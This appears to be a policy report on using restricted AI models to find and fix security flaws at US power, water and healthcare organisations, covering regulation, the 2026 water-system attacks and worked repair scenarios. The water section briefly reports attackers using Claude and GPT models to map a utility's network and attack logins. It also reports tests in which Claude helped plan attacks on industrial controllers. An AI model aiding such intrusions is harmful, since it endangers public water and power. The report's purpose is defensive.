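The rule also treats every patch alike, however serious the flaw. A critic writing for Energy Central argues that this makes the rule hugely expensive for the security it provides. Access programmes could raise the cost further, because suppliers that fix more flaws give customers more patches to evaluate in the same 35 days. A model could do a first sort of the patches by matching them to the company's list of devices, but the company would still need records that satisfy an auditor.

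According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), FERC approved eleven revised CIP standards on 19 March, and they take effect on 1 April 2028. The revisions make it easier to use virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software. Engineers can clone virtual machines, so a control centre built from them would be easier to copy for testing.

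The revisions also change the exception for equipment that can't meet a standard. FERC worried that utilities could grant themselves the new exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and reporting requirements. Those reports could show how much old equipment can't meet the standards, which would help developers and governments decide where to send engineers.

### Utilities outside the patch rule

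The 35-day deadlines apply only to computer systems rated high- or medium-impact under NERC's scheme for the bulk electric system, which is roughly the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. A company whose systems all have a low rating is exempt. Most local distribution equipment is also exempt, but the rule covers some of it, such as automatic systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more of demand in an emergency. A town utility that only delivers power to homes may therefore have no federal patch deadline. Nuclear plants follow separate cyber rules for the systems that nuclear regulators oversee.

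A utility outside the rule has less paperwork to do before it tries an AI tool, but also less outside pressure to install the fixes. If a hundred low-impact sites use the same flawed device, an attacker who disables all the sites at once could cause far more trouble than by disabling just one. NLR supports a project on attacks against groups of small energy sources, such as solar panels, that connect to the grid through inverters. FERC has approved a standard, CIP-003-11, that strengthens protection for low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026), but the patch deadlines still don't apply to them.

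### Sending grid information to a model

The standards also protect what NERC calls Bulk Electric System (BES) Cyber System Information, or BCSI. Barber (2026), who leads a compliance team at the Texas regional regulator, describes it in *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* as sensitive, actionable data that could help someone gain unauthorised access to the system. Barber says it doesn't include isolated details such as a single device name or internet address. A diagram showing how to reach every relay in a substation would probably count.

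Companies can lawfully put this information in the cloud. The current standards, CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3, took effect on 1 January 2024 and replaced wording that had unintentionally prevented this. NERC's *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* lists three duties: identify the information, protect its confidentiality and manage who has access to it. But Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* found that companies made only modest use of this option because they lacked solid guidance on documenting compliance.

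An AI developer's data retention makes those duties harder to meet. Under Anthropic's standard 30-day retention, a small group of Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged prompts. A power company that sent its network diagrams would probably have to show an auditor how it controlled that access, although it doesn't choose the reviewers. Keeping the logs in the power company's own cloud account, or under its own encryption keys, should fit the rules better. The company could also replace device names and addresses with consistent false ones, so that the model could still trace a dangerous connection but a thief would learn less.

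*Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that a utility must still prove compliance when a vendor does the work. During an on-site audit, the utility may need the vendor to supply documents overnight and provide experts to explain its controls. A security firm that uses a restricted model for a power company should agree to this in its contract, and may need a similar promise from the AI developer.

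Model updates create another gap. Companies covered by CIP-010 must keep a record of how each system is set up (a baseline) and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in the baseline. A company that relies on a model to sort patches should therefore rerun a set of known test cases after every update.

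NERC is considering a separate "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party systems. In August, HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reported that NERC had published drafts for comment but adopted none, and that formal voting might begin later in the year. For now, companies have to fit AI services into rules written mainly for computers they own.

### From a flawed relay to a planned outage

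Suppose a power company has 12 relays of the same type at four substations, all rated medium-impact. The events are invented, but the deadlines follow the standards in force.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the patch rule requires next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The model finds that a malformed message makes a spare relay restart | Nothing |
| 15 January | Engineers reproduce the fault and tell the manufacturer privately | Nothing |
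| 22 January | The company blocks such messages at its substation firewalls | Nothing |
| 26 March | The manufacturer releases a patch | Evaluate it by 26 April, because the last evaluation was on 22 March |
| 26 April | The company decides that the patch applies | Install it or write a plan by 31 May |
| 21 May | The company adopts a plan to keep the block and install the patch by 29 October | Carry out the plan on time |
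| 12 October | During the first planned outage, engineers patch three relays and repeat the original attack on one | Finish the remaining relays |
| 29 October | Engineers patch the last relay | Nothing more for this patch |

The company waits until October because it needs the lines during the summer, when air conditioning pushes up demand. It uses the time to test the patch on the spare relay. The whole repair takes 291 days, and the company meets every deadline.

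The firewall change, made 11 days after the discovery, brings the biggest early reduction in risk, though the patch rule didn't require it. The change doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside a substation's network. The danger grows on 26 March, when attackers can start comparing the old firmware with the new, and lasts about seven months.

A short delay in releasing a patch can delay its installation by months. If the manufacturer had released the patch in early February, the company might have installed it during spring outages and finished about six months sooner. This gives developers a practical reason to ask power companies for their outage schedules.

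The danger of the wait depends on how skilled attackers are with control equipment. Denaburg judged that AI-assisted attacks were still more likely to fail or cause noisy disruption than to damage the physical grid. That judgement may already be out of date. AISI has since seen models complete its OT range, and *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October on further research showing improvement.

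### OpenAI's meetings with power companies

OpenAI's contacts with power companies are better documented than Anthropic's. In July, OpenAI hosted the security chiefs of a dozen major utilities at its San Francisco headquarters. It held a second gathering in the first week of September for participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia to discuss using Daybreak. The participants included Dominion Energy and Southern California Edison, according to Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*.

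On 9 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met utility executives in Colorado Springs at the annual meeting of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned power companies. Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra Energy attended. Altman explained how OpenAI tries to prevent misuse of its models against the grid and discussed working with the companies through Daybreak. Details were emerging at the time about the role of OpenAI's products in a large cyberattack, which gave the executives good reason to ask about the tools' safety as well as their usefulness.

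None of the six named companies responded to Mak's requests for comment. Their attendance shows interest, but it isn't evidence that they have used Daybreak or fixed anything with it. Glasswing's publicly named members include no power companies. The known participants closest to the grid are suppliers and service firms, such as Hitachi in Anthropic's separate programme for OT.

Money may hold back even large companies, because regulators limit which costs a utility can recover by raising customers' bills. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Mak that utilities "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology". OpenAI's subsidised access could help a utility to start, but OpenAI aims to use up the subsidy within six months, less time than the relay repair took. Before building the model into its routine work, a utility should find out whether its regulator will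 let it recover the cost after the subsidy ends.

### What the industry and the Department of Energy want

The trade associations want help with repairs as well as access. Michael Coe, a vice president at APPA, told S&P Global (2026) in July that he wanted the industry to use the models as a "shield", but that industry and government must then produce and carry out fixes as quickly as the models find flaws. He also said that earlier in the year the Trump administration had encouraged utility executives and AI developers to talk to each other. APPA runs a programme, funded by the Department of Energy, that assesses the security of community-owned utilities' office and OT systems. Its assessments could give a small utility the list of weaknesses it needs before it can make good use of a model.

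CyberScoop's *CESER chief touts AI projects as congressional Dems point to federal cuts* reports that the department's own cybersecurity office is moving from traditional research towards what it calls "AI dominance". One of its projects with Sandia uses language models to help utilities detect a threat and locate its source, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026). Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that officials said in November that AI was also helping to find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. These projects could produce useful tools, but they don't give a utility access to a restricted model.

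The industry's information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC, could help spread what a few companies learn. It runs an automated feed of threat data and, with the Department of Energy, a service that watches members' office networks for advanced attacks (E-ISAC, 2026). Its chief executive asked Congress in December 2025 to fund programmes that give smaller utilities access to threat intelligence (Ball, 2025). The request came four months before Glasswing began, so it doesn't show the centre's position on restricted models.

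Ball also asked Congress to renew the 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share threat information. Geller (2026) reports in *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law* that by early November the law's expiry date had moved from September to December 2026, and electric utilities had joined other industries in calling for renewal. In the relay example, the company could tell other utilities in January, two months before the patch, which messages to block, but its lawyers might advise against it if the protection had lapsed.

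## Water utilities

Most American water utilities are too small to employ a security specialist, and no federal rule sets a deadline for them to install patches. In late July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in about a dozen states, often by logging in to controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. Fixing that kind of weakness may take only a few hours at each site, but many utilities have no staff free to do it.

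### Many small operators

The US has about 148,000 water systems, according to Corman (2026) in *Research-Driven Resilience*. About 53,000 of them are community systems, which supply the same people all year. Corman, who runs a water security project at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, gave these figures to Congress in May. More than 90% of community systems serve fewer than 10,000 people, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Hospitals often belong to chains that share computer systems and managers, so a chain can correct a setting once for dozens of sites. Most community water systems are independent, and each has to make the correction itself.

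Rural utilities usually have no security expert, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026). The superintendent of public works in Wilder, Idaho, described running a city of about 1,500 people with a staff of two or three. Bigger local governments are often short of specialists too. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Experienced people are also leaving. By Corman's figures, 57% of water operators expect to retire within ten years.

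Utilities depend heavily on water rates set by municipalities, and raising those rates is politically difficult, as Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) explains. Equipment therefore stays in service for decades. Much of it predates remote operation and was connected to the internet later, often by a contractor, to save money or trips to the pumping station. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IT consultants in the water industry frequently install equipment and leave without documenting their work, so a utility may not know that one of its pumps has its own internet connection.

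Some operators have avoided the problem by staying offline. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association says he kept such technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. McLaughlin (2026) quotes him in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, a report on the July attacks for the US broadcaster NPR.

### The 2026 attacks

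Early in the year, ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays) hit the control system of a water treatment plant in North Dakota. Staff had to run the plant by hand for about 16 hours, according to WaterISAC (2026), the sector's information-sharing centre. In April, CISA warned that groups linked to Iran were exploiting internet-connected controllers of a type that water utilities use.

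On a Monday morning in late July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and used a stored supply. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, near Atlanta, advised residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight.

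The attackers reached controllers that had no protection from the internet, some of which still used the factory password, so they appear not to have needed any new flaw. They then changed the passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) named two series of Rockwell Automation controllers and advised owners of other brands to take similar precautions. The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites, which is more worrying than a lockout because a pump could keep running and do the wrong thing.

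CISA (2026) warned that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes. Even well-run utilities could miss some of the exposed equipment, because operators or contractors had connected it through cellular modems that didn't appear in any records.

Official figures for the scale of the attacks measure different things. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes CISA's figure as the first from a federal agency. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports the Texas governor's figure.

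| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| FBI and EPA, 30 July | States where water utilities had reported incidents to the FBI | At least 7 |
| Minnesota officials | Water systems attacked in Minnesota | Over 30 |
| CISA, August | Internet-exposed water and wastewater systems targeted in July | More than 100 |
| Governor of Texas, 31 August | Water systems attacked across the country | 30, in 12 states |

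The governor's total must be too low if Minnesota alone had over 30. CISA's figure is probably the best guide, but it includes attempts that may have had no effect, and one utility may own several exposed systems. None of the figures measures how many people lost water.

By 12 August, the US government had not officially blamed anyone. An unnamed expert told NPR that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Texas governor later called the attacks Iranian-backed.

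There is no good public evidence that the July attackers used AI. The FBI, EPA and CISA don't mention it in their alerts, and trying a factory password doesn't require a powerful model. An unidentified attacker did use AI against the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that investigators from the security firms Dragos and Gambit Security found the attacker had used Claude and GPT models to explore the network, write tools and attack logins. The attacker broke into the utility's office systems, but the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records only an attempt on its control systems.

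WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* concluded that the models had mainly saved time and had contributed no new techniques. Someone with no demonstrated knowledge of OT found a possible route to the control systems within hours of getting into the office network. Small utilities have been safer because few criminals understand their equipment, but AI is weakening that protection. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported in September on tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

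### OpenAI's offer after the attacks

OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and system settings, confirm findings, develop patches and check fixes.

No state or utility appears to have confirmed this publicly. OpenAI doesn't name the teams or say how many fixes there were or how much credit the teams used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* repeats the company's description but adds no evidence from a utility.

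OpenAI's mention of patches is puzzling, because a water utility usually can't patch the software in its controllers. The teams may have been repairing programs that a state or a large utility had written itself, in which case some of the help went to organisations much bigger than Braham. Reviewing the settings was more relevant to the July attacks. If OpenAI had divided the full $1 million equally among the systems in CISA's count, each would have received less than $10,000. That could pay for plenty of model use at a small utility, but not for much of an engineer's time.

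### The MS-ISAC pilot

The pilot that OpenAI and MS-ISAC announced on 3 September offers more training. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, says it will include state, local, tribal and territorial governments and infrastructure organisations that differ in size, region and security experience. Participants use OpenAI's models to find, confirm and rank weaknesses, and get guided training and hands-on help with the repairs. The work follows the Center's list of basic security measures, so participants will probably spend some time on passwords and network connections as well as flaws in code. The Center also plans to publish guidance and lessons for organisations that didn't take part.

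The pilot lasts six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so it would end in about March 2027. Neither partner appears to have published results by early December, but it is too early to count that against the pilot. OpenAI did not say at the launch how many organisations were in the first group.

An average across all participants could hide the difference between a state agency with a security team that does well and a two-person waterworks that drops out. The Center should therefore report separately on utilities without security staff, including how many finished the training, how many fixes they installed and how many hours of outside help each one needed. Those hours will largely determine what a bigger scheme would cost. MS-ISAC has had less federal support since CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center in 2025.

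### What one technician can do with a model

A technician who looks after a whole waterworks can use a model for the parts of security work that involve reading, comparing and writing.

| Job | What the model can do | What the technician still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find exposed devices | Compare device lists, firewall rules and scan results | Visit the sites and look for equipment missing from the records |
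| Check settings | Point out missing passwords and unnecessary connections | Find out who uses each connection before closing it |
| Rank the fixes | Sort them by danger and by the time each one takes | Explain which pumps the town can't do without |
| Draft procedures | Turn notes and manuals into a plan for running the plant by hand | Rehearse the plan and correct it |

Public models can do most of this, so the utility doesn't have to wait for a place in an access programme. Much of the work is also cheap, since the EPA says security improvements often mean changing procedures rather than buying expensive equipment. Written plans are a good place to start, because volunteers who help small utilities found that almost none had documented what to do in an attack. Braham got its water back quickly because its workers could run the pump by hand.

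The technician can start looking for exposed devices with guidance that CISA published on 21 August. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes it as a how-to guide to finding internet-facing weak points before an attacker does. A model can adapt the steps to the utility's equipment, but it can't find a modem that is missing from every file it reads. The utility's mobile-phone bill might reveal the modem, unless the contractor pays for the connection.

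The technician should do the simple fixes before using a model to search for new flaws. Suppose the technician has three hours a week for security (all the times here are invented). Some controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their programs, and setting these switches takes an hour. Changing the passwords takes two hours, disconnecting two controllers from the internet takes four, backing up their programs takes two, and writing and rehearsing a manual plan takes three. Together these fixes take 12 hours, or four weeks. If the technician instead used a model to search the controllers' software and found 40 possible flaws, checking them at four hours each would take about a year, and the technician couldn't repair any of them.

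Those repairs have to come from the supplier, and sometimes no fix exists, as Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told NPR. Once a controller reaches the end of its supported life, the manufacturer stops releasing patches, so the utility has to replace or isolate it. Corman pointed out in May that Project Glasswing's first group included no makers of industrial control systems, though the June expansion may have added some.

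A model also predicts poorly how a change will affect water treatment. It may correctly identify a remote connection as unsafe but have no information that the night operator uses it to adjust the chlorine dose from home. An operator in Vermont told NPR that talking to security experts had made him realise a hacker could burst a pipe by varying the water pressure. A badly timed restart might do similar damage by accident. The model should therefore work from copies of files, with no connection to the controllers, and the person who runs the plant should approve every change. Researchers at Vanderbilt University are working with the organisers of a volunteer scheme to train AI agents that defend water controllers in real time. A utility would need strong evidence from tests before letting such an agent act alone.

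### Direct access or help from others

Direct access to a restricted model suits a large utility with its own security team. A critical organisation with less developed security, such as a small waterworks, is short of time. Several utilities left DEF CON Franklin, the volunteer scheme behind the Vanderbilt project, because other duties, such as replacing lead pipes, took priority.

The volunteers are popular with the utilities they reach, but there are too few of them. The DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association started the scheme in late 2024. By August 2026 it had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states, or about one utility a month. At that rate, the scheme would take thousands of years to visit every small community system. The organisers also found that most of the free offers from security companies were useless to small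 utilities. Some required the utility to buy an expensive device first, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret. AI credits could also be of little use if nobody at the utility has time to work with them.

Franklin pays security firms to do the monitoring. The firms share what they learn through the Water Watch Center, which the rural water association runs. According to Channel Dive, when monitoring software detects a problem, the firm sends the utility a report, and the utility can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. The service is free to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. By 20 November it had reached utilities in 26 states, though that doesn't show how many utilities have it. Braun wants the federal government to take over the funding eventually, because "we can’t fund it with philanthropy forever".

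An ISAC is better at spreading warnings than at doing repairs. WaterISAC quickly held a call for its members about the July attacks, but only about 420 of the 53,000 community water systems are members. It is working with the rural water association to make membership cheaper and easier for small systems.

State teams can send people to help, and they see attacks on many utilities at once. Officials in Braham, Minnesota, learned that other towns had the same problem only after they contacted the state's IT teams. Texas is testing a larger version of this approach in Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot with the White House that began on 31 August. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Dragos are providing Texas water utilities with AI tools, simulated attacks and help with securing systems, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026).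 Texas has a dedicated cyber command to run the project, and many states may not be able to do the same.

Contractors may offer the quickest way to protect many utilities at once. The FBI and EPA noticed similarities between the victims' networks that came from the third parties who set them up, so one contractor's mistake can expose all its customers. If that contractor used a model to check its standard set-up, it could correct the mistake for all of them. Someone else should check the contractor's work too, and a state team or monitoring firm can do this by looking from outside to see whether the controllers are still visible on the internet.

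The best arrangement for a small utility is probably a contractor that fixes the settings, an outside firm that watches the network, and a technician who approves the changes. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, calls for hands-on help for smaller systems, stronger defences at large utilities, and federal support for both.

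### Legal duties and the dispute over federal rules

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers and automated equipment, and prepare an emergency response plan. They must review both every five years and certify to the EPA that they have done so, but they don't have to send in the documents. Systems serving 3,301 to 49,999 people had to certify their latest assessment by 30 June 2026, and the plan is due within six months of that. Many small utilities will therefore be finishing their plans in December 2026, and a model could help draft them.

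Most community water systems, including those of towns the size of Braham and Wilder, are too small for the law to cover. The law also does not cover wastewater systems. It sets no minimum level of security, so a utility could list an exposed controller in its assessment and leave it connected.

The EPA is the lead federal agency for cybersecurity in the water sector, as the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) notes. Under President Biden, the agency tried to require cybersecurity audits but withdrew the rule after several Republican-led states challenged it in court.

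The July attacks revived the argument over regulation. On 10 August two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which covers both water and wastewater. The bill would let the EPA assess utilities' security, set standards with CISA and NIST, and enforce corrections, according to SecurityWeek. Republicans and the industry had long fought such standards, Willson reported in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (2026).

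The industry's position has since changed. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the largest group representing water utilities, now wants minimum requirements but prefers a bill from Republican congressman Rick Crawford. Under that bill, an independent, nongovernmental body would develop the requirements with EPA oversight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This resembles NERC's role in the power industry. People who know treatment plants are less likely to write a rule that interrupts the water supply. They may also be lenient with their own industry, so the strength of the EPA's oversight would matter a great deal.

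Small utilities would still need money under either bill. Senator Schiff's office (2026) accepts that they need more resources to build capacity, and the Schiff bill would authorise $300 million a year through existing water funds. Shared equally among roughly 50,000 community systems, that would be $6,000 each, before wastewater systems took their share. The AWWA has also asked Congress for federal funding and wider eligibility for training grants. In July a Senate committee approved a separate water bill that would open a $25 million-a-year resilience programme to cybersecurity work, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). Trump blamed the states for the attacks, while his administration has cut cyber specialists at the Department of Homeland Security and has not sought to renew cybersecurity grants to states.

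A short federal rule against factory passwords and controllers connected directly to the internet would probably have stopped most of what happened in July. A small utility could also follow it more easily than the power industry's patch deadlines, because it wouldn't have to wait for its supplier. Replacing old controllers would cost far more. Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, doubts that another attack would be enough to change this. He thinks senior officials will first have to persuade people to pay slightly higher water and electricity bills.

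## Hospitals and medical suppliers

A hospital buys most of its software and nearly all its medical devices from other companies, so it depends on its suppliers for repairs as much as a water utility does. Unlike a utility, it may have patients connected to the vulnerable equipment, and its records and logs contain patient information that it can't freely send to an AI company. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, told Digital Health Insights that "people could die" in a long outage.

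### What each organisation can examine and fix

| Organisation | What it could examine with a restricted model | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its network, settings, user accounts and any programs it wrote; spare devices, if the licence allows | Settings, network barriers and its own programs |
| Maker of medical devices | The source code of its pumps, monitors and scanners | The device's software, though a flaw in a bought-in component may need another company's patch |
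| Supplier of records, billing or laboratory software | Its source code, and its servers if it hosts the software | The software, and the installed copies too if it hosts them |

If a hospital asks a model to review its settings, some of the weaknesses the model finds will be ones the hospital chose deliberately. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium describes examples in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, an interview by Zorz (2026). Computers on wards stay logged in for a whole shift, and "break-glass" access lets a clinician open any record in an emergency and explain later. A bank would remove both, but doing so in a hospital could delay treatment, and busy staff would probably find a way around the new control. Someone who works on the wards should therefore read the model's list before the security team acts on it.

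Device makers often share components, so one flaw can affect many products. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of flaws in Axeda, a remote-access program that several makers had built into their devices. An attacker could use the flaws to take full control of the computer running Axeda. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists similar warnings about an operating system and a logging library. For flaws like these, giving a model to the component's supplier does more good than giving it to any one device maker.

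Suppliers of records software can also protect many hospitals with one patch, but hospitals are slow to install it because clinical services must keep running. Some large health systems are trying to speed up. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, UNC Health described warning its clinical teams about quicker maintenance windows, and Jefferson Health said it was preparing for same-day patching. The chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland expected that code might eventually change every night, which would require fully automated testing.

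Most hospitals are a long way from that. They dealt with 6% of the cyber risks identified in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier, Healthcare Dive reported, citing the security company Fortified Health Security. That quarter ended a week before Project Glasswing began, so hospitals were already falling behind when the programme started to produce more patches.

### Rules for device makers

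Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, a company that asks the FDA for permission to sell one has had to provide:

- a plan for monitoring and fixing flaws found after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
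- evidence of processes that keep the device secure, with patches on a regular cycle for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones
- a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device

The inventory makes a model's findings easier to use. When Mythos Preview found the flaw in the wolfSSL cryptography library, a maker with good inventories could have looked up which of its products contained the library. The law requires the maker to give the inventory to the FDA but not to every customer, so a hospital should ask for a copy in its purchase contract.

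Many devices in use are older than the law. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2015 may have no inventory, unless the maker has since applied to change the pump. A model could help by searching the finished software for traces of known components, though it might miss some.

The FDA replaced its guidance on these duties in February 2026 with a new version of *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agency recommends testing devices extensively, including with simulated attacks, and designing them so they can be patched promptly. A restricted model is well suited to such testing. The maker's duties also continue after the device goes on sale, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) points out, and false statements to the government about security could lead to a fraud case.

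A device maker's lawyers may be nervous about a scan that produces forty serious findings at once, because the company would then know about all of them. FDA guidance from 2016 encourages makers to tell customers about a dangerous flaw within 30 days of learning of it and to distribute a fix within 60. A maker that meets both targets and some other conditions can avoid a formal report to the agency. It could scan one product at a time to keep the work manageable. Not scanning would be a poor defence, since an attacker can buy a used pump and search it for flaws with an open-weight model.

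The FDA doesn't usually need to review a change made only to strengthen a device's security, though device makers sometimes blame the agency for slow patches. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices* quotes the agency's examples of changes that may still need a new submission, including changes to authentication or encryption, new ways to connect, and a different update mechanism. A patch that makes a pump ignore a malformed message would probably not need review, while one that replaces its login system might. The maker has to test either patch to confirm that the pump still delivers the right dose.

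### Sending patient information to an AI company

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US privacy law for patients. It requires healthcare providers and their business partners to keep patient data confidential, and violations can lead to fines in the millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals*. Source code and firewall rules normally contain no patient data, so HIPAA rarely stops a device maker from scanning its own software.

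System logs are more difficult because they may record which nurse opened which patient's chart, and when. Health-ISAC's *Critical Ivanti Xtraction Vulnerability* (2026) warned in May that a flaw in one reporting tool could expose internal logs containing patient identifiers. A hospital investigating a break-in would want a model to read logs like these.

A hospital needs a business associate agreement before it sends patient information to an AI developer. This is a contract in which the developer accepts duties under HIPAA. If a security firm uses the developer's model on the hospital's behalf, the hospital needs an agreement with the firm, and the firm needs one with the developer. The requirement also covers encrypted patient data, because US regulators treat a company that stores it as a business associate even if the company doesn't hold the key. Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital officer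 of Baptist Health South Florida, told Becker's Hospital Review that these agreements make healthcare purchasing take longer.

The agreement should specify whether the developer's staff can read flagged prompts and how long the developer keeps them. National Law Review's *The White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) also advises healthcare organisations to ask whether the vendor trains models on their data and which subcontractors it uses, and to seek audit rights and quick notice of incidents. A hospital shouldn't assume that an existing AI contract covers security work. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* describes Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare as having HIPAA-ready infrastructure, but that product is separate from the restricted models.

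The hospital can avoid much of this by removing patient information first. HIPAA lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including some that investigators need, such as internet addresses, device serial numbers and exact dates. The hospital can replace the addresses and serial numbers with invented codes, and the dates with the time elapsed since the incident began. A model can still detect that one account opened 400 charts in an hour. For simulated attacks on a records system, the hospital should use a copy filled with fictional patients, because a successful attack on the real system would expose real records to the model.

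### A flaw in an infusion pump

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. In December 2021, the US government warned that flaws in one such product, Fresenius Kabi's Agilia Connect system, could let a remote attacker change settings. The maker produced new software, but about 1,200 pumps needed hardware changes. The FDA relayed advice for protecting those pumps in the meantime. The agency knew of no patient harmed by the flaws.

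An invented case shows how a hospital might handle something similar today. The hospital has 300 pumps of one type, and patients use up to 240 at once. A security firm uses a restricted AI model to test a spare pump and finds that the pump accepts a new drug library from any computer on the network. This file sets safe dose limits for each drug, so an attacker who replaced it could remove the warning that stops a nurse from entering ten times the intended dose. The hospital can't change the pump's software, so it reports the flaw privately to the maker.

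**Interim protection.** On the same day, the hospital changes its network so that the pumps can exchange data only with the server that manages them. It checks that server for intruders and restricts who can log in to it. The hospital could also switch off the pumps' wireless connections, which they don't need to deliver drugs. But nurses would then have to enter more settings by hand, and technicians would have to go to each pump to change its dose limits. A typing error is more likely to cause harm than an attack, so the hospital leaves the wireless on.

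**Taking pumps out of use.** Withdrawing all 300 pumps would remove the cyber risk but create a much larger clinical risk. Nurses can run some fluids by gravity and count the drops, but that is too imprecise for drugs that keep up a patient's blood pressure. With only 60 pumps to spare, the hospital would have to borrow others, cancel operations or send patients elsewhere. The hospital's doctors, nurses and equipment engineers decide with the security team to keep the pumps in use. They also agree in advance what would change their minds, such as finding a drug library that nobody at the hospital approved. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, its chief executive, Denise Anderson, recommended making such plans and said that teams would need to patch faster and prepare to take devices offline to do it.

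**The maker's fix.** The maker confirms the flaw and changes the software so that the pump checks who sent the file. This is a change to authentication, one of the FDA's examples, so the maker has to work out whether the fix needs a new submission. If it does, the fix could take months longer. The maker also tests doses, alarms and battery life, and makes sure the management server works with updated and old pumps at the same time. Otherwise the first pumps to get the fix might lose their connection.

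**Installation across the wards.** Technicians can update a pump only when no patient is using it, so the hospital updates its spares first and then swaps them for pumps on the wards, updating 18 a day. Thirty of the 300 pumps are too old for the new software and need new hardware. The other 270 should take 15 working days, but pumps move around the hospital with patients, and after three weeks the technicians still can't find 12 of them. The hospital has updated 258 pumps, or 86%, and keeps the network block in place for the other 42. It asks ward staff to check their cupboards for the 12 missing pumps.

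An imaging system would be easier to find but harder to take out of use. A small hospital may have only one CT scanner, so an update means cancelling appointments and perhaps sending suspected stroke patients to another hospital for a few hours. The maker's engineers often install the update, and the hospital can combine this with routine maintenance. Some older scanners will never get a patch, so the hospital has to isolate them until it can afford replacements.

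### Healthcare's place in Glasswing

Before June, health systems complained that they were not included in Project Glasswing. Edathumparampil wanted AI developers to bring in both hospitals and the companies that write their software. The expansion on 2 June added healthcare, and health system leaders told Becker's they were encouraged, according to Awesome Capital's *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026).

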